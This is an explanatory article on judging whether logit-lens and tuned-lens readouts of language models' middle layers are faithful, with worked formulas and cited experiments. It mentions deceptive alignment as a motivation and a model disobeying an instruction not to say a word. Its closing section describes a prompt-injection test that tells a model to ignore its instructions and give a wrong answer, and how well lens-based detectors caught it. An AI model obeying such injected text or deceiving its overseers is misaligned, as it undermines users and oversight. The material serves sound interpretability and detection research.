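# How to tell whether a readout of a language model's middle layers reflects what the model computes

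## What a readout of a middle layer is, and four ways to judge it

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every word piece that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the passage and runs the model again. The model computes the probabilities through dozens of layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Since 2020, researchers have published a series of methods that turn the numbers from the middle layers into words, called a readout.

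Much of the interest in readouts comes from AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, argues that safety measures based only on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model behaves as its developers want only while that serves some other goal. Investigators hope a readout will show what the model is computing, whatever its behaviour. It is hard to check whether a readout does this, because nobody has a list of what the model computed to compare with the readout's words.

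### From tokens to probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which include short common words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It converts each token in the prompt to a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers, and passes the vectors through 48 layers. *Week 1*, the opening notes of a Northeastern University course on the subject, presents the result as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. The vector in each cell is called an activation.

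Layers add to the vectors and do not replace them. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ and F is whatever that layer computes. One part of F, attention, brings in information from the columns of earlier tokens. The other part, a small neural network known as an MLP, transforms the vector in place. The running total in each column is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it.

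After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, which form the final output distribution, p_final.

The last vector has a translation into words because developers train the model on that translation. The training score depends only on p_final. An activation at layer 20 has no matrix trained to translate it into words. Only the rest of the model operates on it, and those operations treat it as numbers.

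The individual numbers also have no meaning on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so in theory the 700th number in the list has no special significance. In practice the coordinates are not wholly arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common algorithm for adjusting a model's weights during training, but the finding doesn't tell us what each coordinate means. The way the model represents information also changes with depth. Belrose and colleagues compared the statistics of activations across the layers of one model and found that they differed more the further apart two layers were, often with a sharp change at the final layer. Neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other because each layer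 only adds an update, but training doesn't require layer 20 to represent France in a form that the unembedding can decode.

Every method of reading a middle layer must therefore supply its own translation. The simplest applies the unembedding directly to the layer's activation, skipping the remaining layers. Others first fit a correction for each layer, and the most recent give the activation to a second language model that writes sentences about it. Each choice is an assumption, and a wrong one can still produce sensible-looking words. In the Northeastern notes, early decoding of the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" gives "thing", then "jazz", then "horn" twice, and finally "trumpet" at progressively later layers. The notes warn students that such an observation does not show that the model uses the intermediate words to reach the answer.

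### One prompt under four criteria

The obvious way to complete the prompt "The capital of the country that makes champagne is" with "Paris" is to first identify the country as France, a word found in neither the prompt nor the output. A concept like this is a hidden step. The prompt is nearly identical to a sentence in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which an interpretability researcher wrote at Anthropic's request in 2026. In this simplified example, the vocabulary has three entries, two methods read the same middle-layer activation, and the probabilities are illustrative.

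| | Paris | France | other | Top token matches the model's | KL to final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | | |
| Readout A | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | yes | 0.04 nats |
| Readout B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | no | 1.89 nats |

The oldest and crudest criterion is next-token agreement, the share of positions at which the readout's top token is also the model's:

agreement = (1/N) Σ 1[top token of p_readout = top token of p_final]

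where the sum runs over N positions and the bracket counts one for a match and zero otherwise. It answers a narrow question: could someone who saw only this layer's readout name the token that the model is about to produce? On the champagne prompt A scores a match and B a miss.

Agreement ignores everything below first place. The KL divergence compares the whole of the two distributions:

KL(p_final || p_readout) = Σ p_final(v) × ln( p_final(v) / p_readout(v) )

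with the sum over every token v. The result is in nats, and zero means that the distributions are identical. For A the three terms are 0.106, −0.018 and −0.050, which come to about 0.04. For B they are 1.978, −0.074 and −0.018, or about 1.89. The question here is how closely the readout anticipates the model's final probabilities, and Belrose and colleagues train their method to make this number as small as possible.

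Almost all of B's penalty comes from the first term, which reflects the probability B failed to give to Paris. The formula does not account for where that probability went. Suppose a third readout gives Paris 0.10, France 0.10 and unrelated words 0.80. It scores 1.76 nats, slightly better than B, even though B names the hidden step and the third readout is mostly noise. This follows from the definition of KL divergence and isn't a flaw in it, but we cannot tell from a bad score whether a readout found something other than the answer or found nothing.

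Causal intervention asks something different: does the output depend on what the readout names? The experimenter needs a direction for the concept, a vector v in the same space as the activation. A lens provides one for each token. Ablation removes the activation's component along that direction,

h′ = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

and lets the remaining layers run on h′. A swap exchanges two concepts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, place the two directions side by side in a matrix V, compute the activation's coordinates c along them (c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V) and set

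h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ switches the two coordinates. If the activation has 4 units of France and 1 of Japan, ablating France leaves 0 and 1, while the swap leaves 1 and 4. The rest of the activation stays as it was. A model that gets to Paris by way of France should now lean towards Tokyo.

For swaps, the usual score is the share of prompts on which the top answer changes to the one the new concept implies. For ablation, Gurnee and colleagues measure the KL divergence between the model's output before and after the edit. A higher value is better here, unlike in the second criterion, which uses the same formula to test how close the readout is to the final output. As a control, Barez and colleagues also ablate random components of matching size to see whether they do as much damage.

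Belrose and colleagues set a stricter standard with two requirements. Directions that strongly affect the readout should also strongly affect the model's output, and they should affect both in the same way. Under the second requirement, which they call stimulus-response alignment, if an edit doubles the readout's probability for "dog", the model's own output should change similarly. A readout fails this requirement if it links an important direction to the wrong word.

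Intervention gives the strongest evidence of the four, but its results still need interpretation. A null result can mean that the model holds the same information in a second place, so Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged behaviour does not prove that the information is unused. A positive result can also mislead. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence for claims about model internals, describes an earlier demonstration that editing a direction can change the output through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. The direction then appears to have a role that it does not ordinarily have.

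Swapping France for Japan in the champagne prompt could produce Tokyo even if the model never represents France as a step. The model might combine a general "Frenchness" with a separate "capital city" signal, or the direction for France might lie close to the direction for Paris. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* raises both possibilities but argues that the timing of the effect counts against them. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped hidden steps and final answers at different depths, the swaps of hidden steps took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. If the hidden step and the final answer were versions of one signal, both swaps should work equally well at the same depth. The reviewer's own reproduction on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, gave less clear results, with the two swaps about equally effective on some prompts.

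The remaining criterion is use in a downstream task. Give people, or an auditing program, a job to do with the readout and without it, and compare. Barez and colleagues write the gain for a prediction task as

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

and define a matching quantity for repairing a model's errors. Much depends on the job. Someone who has to guess the model's next word will do better with readout A, and someone who has to work out how the model got there will do better with B. Unlike the other three criteria, this one measures what a user actually wants. It is also the furthest removed from the activation, since a readout may help for reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy.

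### Faithful or merely plausible

People want faithfulness from a readout, not just a score. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausible explanations from faithful ones, and later discussion builds on that distinction. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's output. Their example is a text generator that engineers train on human-written explanations. Its output will sound like a person explaining a decision, but it isn't guaranteed to match how the model decided. They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge has no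 reason to doubt it.

The same paper argues against judging faithfulness by usefulness. Its example is a system that highlights the words on which a model supposedly relied, but actually picks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model more when the highlighting looks sensible, and their decisions would improve even though every highlight is false. They would improve because how good the explanation looks is correlated with whether the model is correct.

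Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They also exclude human-supplied correct answers, because these bring in ideas about how the model ought to reason. Both objections apply to readout B, which looks right because a person would go from champagne to France to Paris. A model trained on enough text in which "champagne" and "Paris" appear together could skip France. The same doubt applies to any test that scores a lens by how often it recovers hidden steps that researchers picked in advance.

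Agreement and KL divergence avoid human opinion but introduce an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a family of tests that count an explanation as unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. They say these tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The champagne prompt is a counterexample, because a model could reach Paris either through France or by direct association. A readout could match the output perfectly without showing which route the model took.

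No agreed test has emerged since. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, reported that there was no universally accepted metric for the faithfulness of language models' self-explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats validation as an open problem, because the available tests are proxies with different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

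Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation has to get right. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. If France really is a step in the computation, knowing this should help the observer guess what the model will say when the prompt asks for the country's currency instead of its capital. Looking plausible is less likely to be enough here than in the highlighting example, though an explanation could still help by reminding the observer of something true about the world. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of one family of text-writing readouts, requires that an internal state really do the job the explanation assigns to it when the model produces its output. An explanation can meet one standard and fail the other. *What Would Falsify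 It?* notes that a model explaining its own answers could pass every behavioural test while its explanation never draws on the cause of the answer, and that the reverse can also happen. Since a readout is meant to report what happens inside the model, the second standard seems like the right one for it, and successful prediction is useful but indirect evidence that the readout meets it.

Faithfulness also need not be all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so there will always be inputs on which it departs from the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that strictly faithful interpretation was "a 'unicorn' which will likely never be found" and asked for criteria for deciding when a method is faithful enough to use. They suggested grading methods by model and task, since a method might be adequate for film reviews and poor for question answering,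 and by region of the input space, down to a single input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful relative to a particular model, a family of interventions and a tolerance for error. The paper also restricts the interventions to states for which training has prepared the model, for instance by keeping edits within the range of values that activations normally take. A method can score well on average on ordinary text and still fail on the rare prompt that makes the model misbehave, which is a reason for anyone looking for such behaviour to prefer grades for particular inputs when they are available.

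### Present, used, complete

Suppose a lens puts "France" at the top of its list. Someone who relies on this readout may be claiming that the activation contains information about France, that the model uses that information, or that the list omits nothing important. Each claim needs different evidence, and much of the disagreement over readouts comes from confusing them.

Presence is the weakest claim, but it can still be false. A sufficiently powerful decoder may work out France from other information in the activation, even if the activation doesn't encode France in any meaningful sense. Barez and colleagues describe a check for probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property in activations. Researchers train a second probe on random labels and compare the two accuracies. The gap shows how much of the first probe's success comes from the activation rather than the probe's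 own capacity. Agreement and KL divergence provide some evidence of presence, but only for information about the next token.

Testing whether a model uses what a readout reports requires intervening on the activation and specifying the task, since the model may use the information for one task and not another. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with eight short passages, each in a recognisable language that the text never named. With a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in their readout at similar rates whatever the task. They then swapped the direction for Spanish with the one for French. When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, however, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French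 sentence that the researchers had inserted. The readout "Spanish" was accurate about what the activation held in every case, but it was accurate about what the model relied on only when the model was answering the questions.

Completeness is the hardest of the three to establish, and safety work relies on it most, because an investigator who stops after finding nothing alarming in a readout has assumed that the readout is complete. Barez and colleagues list partial measures, such as the share of inputs on which the identified components have a real effect, or the share of an activation's variation that a reconstruction fails to capture. Some text-writing methods use reconstruction of the activation as their main test. A lens is also inherently incomplete because it can name only single tokens. A word like "photoperiodism" may take several tokens, so "photo" alone on the lens's list could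 belong to many different ideas.

A readout can also omit something the model is using at that moment. Gurnee and colleagues had a model continue passages whose lines were of roughly constant width. The model broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some record of how many characters it had written. Yet numbers were almost absent from the readout across eleven passages, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model directly how long a line was, numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions in one passage, and the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

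## The logit lens, judged by agreement with the next token

The logit lens is the oldest of the lenses and needs no training. In the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist took the steps that turn GPT-2's last activation into words and applied them to activations from earlier layers. Nostalgebraist named the method after logits, the usual term for a model's token scores before softmax. A few months earlier, in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had tried much the same method on BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks. They found that BERT's output layer could reconstruct the input sentence from any layer. Later work on readouts mostly builds on nostalgebraist's version.

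To read an activation h(ℓ), rescale it with the model's own final normalization, multiply by the unembedding W_U and apply softmax:

lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax( W_U norm(h(ℓ)) )

Belrose and colleagues show what the formula leaves out. The model's real scores come from

W_U norm( h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ)) + F(h(ℓ+1)) + … )

where each F is what one of the remaining layers adds, and the lens sets all of these additions to zero.

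People often describe the result as what the model would predict if it had to stop at that layer, which is accurate only if the layer already uses the same coordinates as the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states this assumption as the requirement that a concept in a middle layer already lie along the direction it will have at the end. To show how this could fail, nostalgebraist imagined a model that performs exactly GPT-2's computation, except that each layer first rotates the vector arbitrarily. The model would give the same answers as GPT-2, but the lens would print nonsense.

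The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so keeping the old coordinates is the easiest thing to learn. Developers also usually train with weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. For example, a change of size 4 in one layer would add 16 to the penalty, while changes of size 1 in four layers would add a total of 4. Both reasons are much weaker for layers as far apart as 5 and 48.

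### Improving guesses in GPT-2

The post's evidence was a set of colour-coded grids for short passages, including part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, with the right part of speech or tone, and then better ones. After "an aut", the readout passed through "oreceptor" before it settled on "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" and later a comma, which was GPT-2's actual prediction, although the abstract continues with "billion".

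Exact agreement understated the pattern, so nostalgebraist also tracked the rank of GPT-2's final top token, which was usually near the top by the middle layers. The KL divergence to the final output also fell fairly smoothly after the first layer. nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 forms a reasonable guess about halfway through and then refines it, and speculated that the model mostly "thinks in predictive space".

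*Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* (2023) reported an even clearer sequence in a newer model for the prompt "The capital of Germany is". The first layer's top token was "nt", as in "isn't". Words for "city" in other languages appeared by layer 11, and the probability of "Berlin" rose from under 1 percent to 96 percent between layers 20 and 24.

Other evidence for gradual refinement doesn't depend on the lens. Belrose and colleagues deleted the layers of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, one at a time. Deleting the first layer seriously damaged the predictions, but deleting any other barely changed their quality. At every layer, the update also pointed in a direction that reduces prediction error at least 95 percent of the time, though the alignment was slight. So the layers do seem to improve the prediction little by little, but these results don't show that the unembedding can decode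 the unfinished prediction at each layer.

In an early test, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma" and stopped it just before the second "plasma". GPT-2 predicted the word correctly, but the lens ranked it low until the very last layers. To copy the word, GPT-2 must have kept some record of it, which the lens didn't show at that position. nostalgebraist warned in the post that activations probably hold information that scores over tokens cannot reveal.

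### Models on which the lens fails

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. In a 2021 follow-up, nostalgebraist found that the lens extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models built to replicate GPT-3. Passing the activation through the model's last layer before the unembedding helped only partly. On one passage, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

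They also found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other openly released models, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read rather than a plausible next one. For example, after "The capital of Germany is", the top token would be "is".

This is close to what nostalgebraist had expected of GPT-2, with early layers resembling the input, late layers resembling the output, and a gradual change in between. Instead, the input seemed to vanish after a single layer of GPT-2, which the post emphasized. Results from BLOOM and OPT suggest that this was specific to GPT-2. Even in GPT-2, it was partly an effect of how the input's presence was measured, since an addendum to the post showed that input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or low thousands, which is high in a vocabulary of 50,257.

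When the logit lens returns the input token, it scores close to zero on agreement with the next token, but the readout may still be correct. Many models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into scores at the end. In these models, the starting vector decodes to the input token almost by construction, and if the early layers leave most of that vector in place, the input token still gets the highest score. The readout would then accurately describe what the activation holds, but it would be a mistake to call it a prediction.

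Larger models now tend to keep separate input and output embedding matrices, which need not resemble each other. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared the two matrices in a version of the open model OLMo-1B in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. The average cosine similarity between a token's two vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, was 0.012. Even after the best linear mapping between the matrices, it was only 0.574. The shared-coordinates assumption is therefore false in such a model even before the first layer, so we should expect the logit lens to produce gibberish from the early layers.

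Using a single matrix doesn't solve the problem, however. Lopardo and colleagues also fitted a correction for each layer to two versions of OLMo-1B. Even after correction, the readout at the input was about 9.2 bits from the final output in the version with one matrix and 7.0 bits in the version with two. (A bit is about 0.69 nats.) They argue that training shapes a shared matrix mainly for the output, so the early layers get a poor encoding of the input.

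### Bias and the betting argument

Even when the lens's output is readable, its probabilities can be systematically wrong. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's distribution over a large sample of text and compared it with the average final output. Averaging removes the effect of any particular sentence, so a lens that was only uncertain could still match the final output on average. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure, despite the models' very different sizes. The lens consistently gave some tokens too much probability and others too little, up to the end of the network.

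Part of the cause may be that the lens formula sets the later layers' contributions to zero. If those layers add nearly the same vector for every text, the final normalization and the unembedding come to depend on that vector, and the lens leaves it out.

Belrose and colleagues argue that this bias is a reason not to treat the sequence of readouts as beliefs that the model revises as it takes in more evidence. Their reason is that a rational agent's beliefs do not move in a direction anyone can predict. An agent that expects to raise an estimate should raise it now, because otherwise somebody can make money by betting on the change.

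Suppose that commas make up 4 percent of a text. The model's final output assigns commas an average probability of 4 percent, but the logit lens at layer 10 assigns them an average of only 1 percent. At layer 10's odds, a ticket that pays a dollar if the next token is a comma costs one cent on average. Someone who bought a ticket at every position would get back four cents for each cent spent, without reading the text.

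The argument refutes the claim that the lens shows the model's beliefs at each layer. The layer may still contain the relevant information, since an observer who knew the bias could correct for it. The tuned lens, introduced in the same paper, learns such a correction. A model also need not have anything like a belief at layer 10. But a word's probability may rise between two layers because the bias has shrunk rather than because the model has computed anything new about the sentence, so individual grids are less informative than they look.

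### From agreement to faithfulness

When the lens agrees with the output at some layer, that layer may not have contributed to the match. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an answer written early stays there unless something removes it. In the Germany example, "Berlin" was at 96 percent by layer 24, and the remaining layers mostly reweighted other ways to continue, such as "the" or "home". The readout at layer 28 can match the output because layer 28 inherited the answer, whatever else that layer was computing. At the last layer, the lens is the model's own output calculation, so agreement there is perfect by definition.

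A common remedy is to decode only what one layer adds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls this direct logit attribution and recommends it for finding which component writes the answer, rather than where the answer becomes visible. Even this doesn't establish that the output depends on that component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind, using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They passed each layer's contribution through the unembedding and measured how much it raised the score of the model's top token. Then they replaced the contribution with one from a different prompt and measured how far the score fell.

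For most prompts and layers, the replacement did less damage than the unembedding implied, although it should do at least as much because it also disrupts whatever later layers build on the contribution. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers, because the rest of the network compensated. In one case, after the researchers disabled attention at layer 18, attention at layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some MLP layers that normally lower the top token's score also lowered it less. The unembedding correctly showed that layer 18 promoted the answer in the undisturbed model, but it would have been wrong to infer that the answer would fail without layer 18.

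Disagreement with the next token is also hard to interpret. When *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* decoded what attention added at layer 24, the tokens were related to countries even when neither the prompt nor the likely continuations were. For the prompt "Pineapples are a delicious fruit", the readout included Hawaii, while the model went on to write that they "can be eaten fresh". These readouts all count as misses when judged by agreement, but they look like real associations, and a layer doesn't have to hold only its guess at the next word.

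Some uses of the logit lens depend on its disagreeing with the model's output. Belrose and colleagues describe earlier work that gave models prompts containing deliberately wrong examples. The bad examples often affected predictions decoded from earlier layers less than they affected the final answer, so an agreement score would have penalized those layers for correct predictions. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the lens on character-counting tasks to find where a model suppresses a correct answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites experiments in which the logit lens and its derivatives exposed facts that the model had been instructed not to reveal.

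Disagreement with the next token is not a good sign in itself. The rotated model that nostalgebraist imagined would also disagree at every layer but the last, and its readouts would contain nothing of interest. Agreement therefore depends on whether a layer uses the same coordinates as the output and whether the answer is present by that layer, and it doesn't show what the layer is computing.

### The lens in 2026

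The results on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT are old, but the logit lens is still widely used, mostly on later layers. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) calls it a standard readout with "a well-documented failure at middle layers". *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, applies it only to the last ten layers. Gurnee and colleagues, whose Jacobian lens recovers hidden steps from earlier layers, describe the logit lens as very useful in practice where it works.

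Researchers have also become more careful about what they infer from the logit lens. Barez and colleagues say that its tokens show at most what someone could recover from an activation, not what the model uses. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers repeatedly, treats a high lens score as evidence only about what is represented, and adds interventions to test whether the model uses that state.

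*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why a model sometimes produces a word after being told not to. Through layer 21 of 28, the lens gave the forbidden word almost no probability in any condition. When the model followed the instruction, the word's probability then peaked around layer 25 and fell, but when it disobeyed, the probability kept climbing. This difference is probably real, because the lens is most dependable in late layers. The paper also takes the low probabilities in earlier layers to mean that the model had not yet activated the word. However, the word could equally have been present in a form the unembedding cannot decode, and these two explanations cannot be distinguished using the lens alone.

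## The tuned lens, judged by closeness to the final output

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer already uses the last layer's coordinates and that the layers in between add nothing. Belrose and colleagues kept the unembedding but replaced both assumptions with quantities fitted to data. Their tuned lens places an affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a fixed vector) between each layer's activation and the unembedding:

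tuned(h(ℓ)) = softmax( W_U norm( A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ) ) )

The vector b(ℓ) represents what the remaining layers add on average. The matrix A(ℓ) converts the activation to the last layer's coordinates, which includes handling "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates that vary far more than the rest and appear only at some layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the activations. A lens that relies on such a coordinate can score badly at a layer without it, for reasons unrelated to the text.

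Training starts with A as the identity matrix and b as zero, which is the logit lens. It then adjusts both to minimize the average KL(p_final || p_tuned) over ordinary text, while the model's weights stay fixed. The target is the model's whole output distribution, not the actual next word. Belrose and colleagues chose this target because a probe trained on correct answers may learn things that the model never learned, and learning such things does not reduce the tuned lens's loss.

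The maps are small and quick to train. For a model with GPT-2's dimensions, each matrix has about 2.6 million entries, while learning a new unembedding for each layer would take 80 million entries per layer. Training used about 65 million tokens and took less than an hour on one server with eight GPUs.

### Gains in perplexity and bias

Belrose and colleagues trained tuned lenses for GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest, with 20 billion parameters, and evaluated each on 16.4 million tokens. Their main measure was perplexity, which reflects how much probability the readout gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 20 is as good as guessing evenly among 20 tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family. On BLOOM 560M, its perplexity was lower whether or not both lenses first passed the activation through the model's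 last layer, the partial fix that nostalgebraist had tried on GPT-Neo.

The systematic bias also fell sharply. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens did not consistently favour some tokens over others, as the logit lens had. This follows almost directly from the training. If we ignore the normalization, the loss stops improving with respect to b only when

W_Uᵀ ( average p_tuned − average p_final ) = 0

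so training pushes the two averages together in every direction in which b can move the scores. The betting argument against the logit lens loses most of its force here, but low bias isn't independent evidence that the readout is accurate about any particular sentence.

The same caution applies to closeness to the output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses and found that the tuned lens was closest to the model's output at every depth, which they noted was true by construction. In early layers, they traced nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens to the learned bias, which is the same for every prompt.

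Two results on transfer are more informative, because the training objective doesn't guarantee them. First, a map trained for one layer usually works at nearby layers with only a modest loss, which tends to be smaller when the two layers' activations have similar statistics (a rank correlation of −0.78). Second, maps trained on LLaMA 13B also work on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA further. On general web text, the LLaMA maps were at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than maps trained on Vicuna, and on a set of assistant conversations the two did not differ significantly. Both results suggest that the maps capture something real about how coordinates change with depth.

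Another experiment in the paper shows why sensible-looking words need a control. Belrose and colleagues used the lenses to decode parts of the model's weights, and scored each list of top tokens by how similar its words were to one another. For one set of attention matrices in a small Pythia model, the logit lens scored 0.116 on the real weights and 0.070 on randomly shuffled ones. The tuned lens scored 0.167 and 0.116, so its score on shuffled weights matched the logit lens's score on real ones. The gap between real and shuffled weights was only slightly larger for the tuned lens (0.051) than for the logit lens (0.047).

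### Two causal tests

A probe can predict the output well from features that the model ignores. To find out whether the tuned lens does this, Belrose and colleagues set two requirements and tested each one. The directions that are important to the lens must also be important to the model, and they must be important in the same way.

The test of the first requirement, causal basis extraction, begins with the lens alone. Take a direction v of length 1 and, in every activation, replace the component along v with its average over the dataset:

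h′ = h + ((h̄ − h) · v) v

where h̄ is the average activation. Setting the component to zero could mislead. If a coordinate is nearly always around 50, the rest of the model may rely on it as a constant, and zeroing it would do damage even though it says nothing about the text. The influence of v is how far the edit moves the lens's distribution on average:

σ(v) = E[ KL( tuned(h) || tuned(h′) ) ]

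An optimizer searches for the direction the lens depends on most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on.

The experimenters then measure a direction's influence on the model. They erase the direction from the layer's activations at all positions at once, run the remaining layers, and record the KL divergence between the original output and the new one. At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction strongly affected the lens without also affecting the model's output, so at this layer the lens wasn't relying on features that the model doesn't use.

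The evidence is weaker that directions important to the model are also important to the lens. Erasing even a direction with almost no influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model was using information that had almost no effect on the lens. The search selects directions only by their influence on the lens, so it could also miss one that matters a great deal to the model but little to the lens. Such a direction might be spread evenly over 100 of the lens's minor directions, and erasing any one of these would leave almost all of it in place.

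The second requirement, stimulus-response alignment, concerns which tokens an edit favours. The test takes the ten most influential directions for the lens and replaces that part of one token's activation with the same part from a randomly chosen text. Values that the model produced itself should disturb the remaining layers less than artificial ones. The change in the lens's log-probabilities is the stimulus S, the change in the model's final log-probabilities is the response R, and the score is a cosine similarity:

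alignment = ⟨S, R⟩ / ( ‖S‖ ‖R‖ )

The calculation weights tokens by their probability in the model's unedited output, so rare tokens count for little.

In Pythia 160M, alignment rose with depth for both lenses and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens at every layer. This is a modest result. The score doesn't measure the size of effects, so a lens that exaggerated every effect tenfold would score the same. Belrose and colleagues also tested each lens on its own ten directions, so the two lenses' scores are based on different edits.

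A larger problem is that both tests compare the lens with the model's output. Suppose that, on the champagne prompt, the activation contains France and the tuned lens has learned to decode it as "Paris". Erasing the France direction lowers "Paris" in both the lens and the model, and replacing it with Japan raises "Tokyo" in both. The lens passes both tests without printing "France". A lens that did print "France" would get a lower alignment score, because the edit would shift the lens from "France" to "Japan" but the output from "Paris" to "Tokyo". Passing the tests is good evidence that the lens's predictions depend on the right parts of the activation, but not that the lens names those parts correctly.

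### Detecting malicious prompts

Belrose and colleagues also tried using the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. They ran Pythia 12B on nine standard question sets, with and without an added message telling the model to ignore its other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the log-probability that the lens gave each possible answer at every layer. They then fitted two standard outlier detectors to these sequences from normal prompts and tested whether the detectors could pick out the injected ones.

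The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a detector rates a random injected prompt as more anomalous than a random normal one. Random guessing would score 0.5. For each lens, the table shows the higher score of the two detectors. The baseline, SRM, measures how far the middle layer's activation lies from its usual range, without using a lens.

| Question set | Accuracy, normal → injected | Tuned lens | Logit lens | SRM |
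|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 60.7% → 6.5% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| MC TACO | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
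| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens beat the logit lens on seven of the nine sets and was perfect on five. But SRM, which doesn't produce words, was also perfect on those five and did much better than the tuned lens on MC TACO. The tuned lens clearly beat SRM only on ARC-Challenge, where the logit lens did nearly as well, so the advantage there probably came from following the prediction across layers, not from the tuning. Detection was also easiest on most of the sets where the attack pushed accuracy close to zero. The sequences include late layers, whose readouts are close to the model's answer, so a detector may have been responding partly to the answer.

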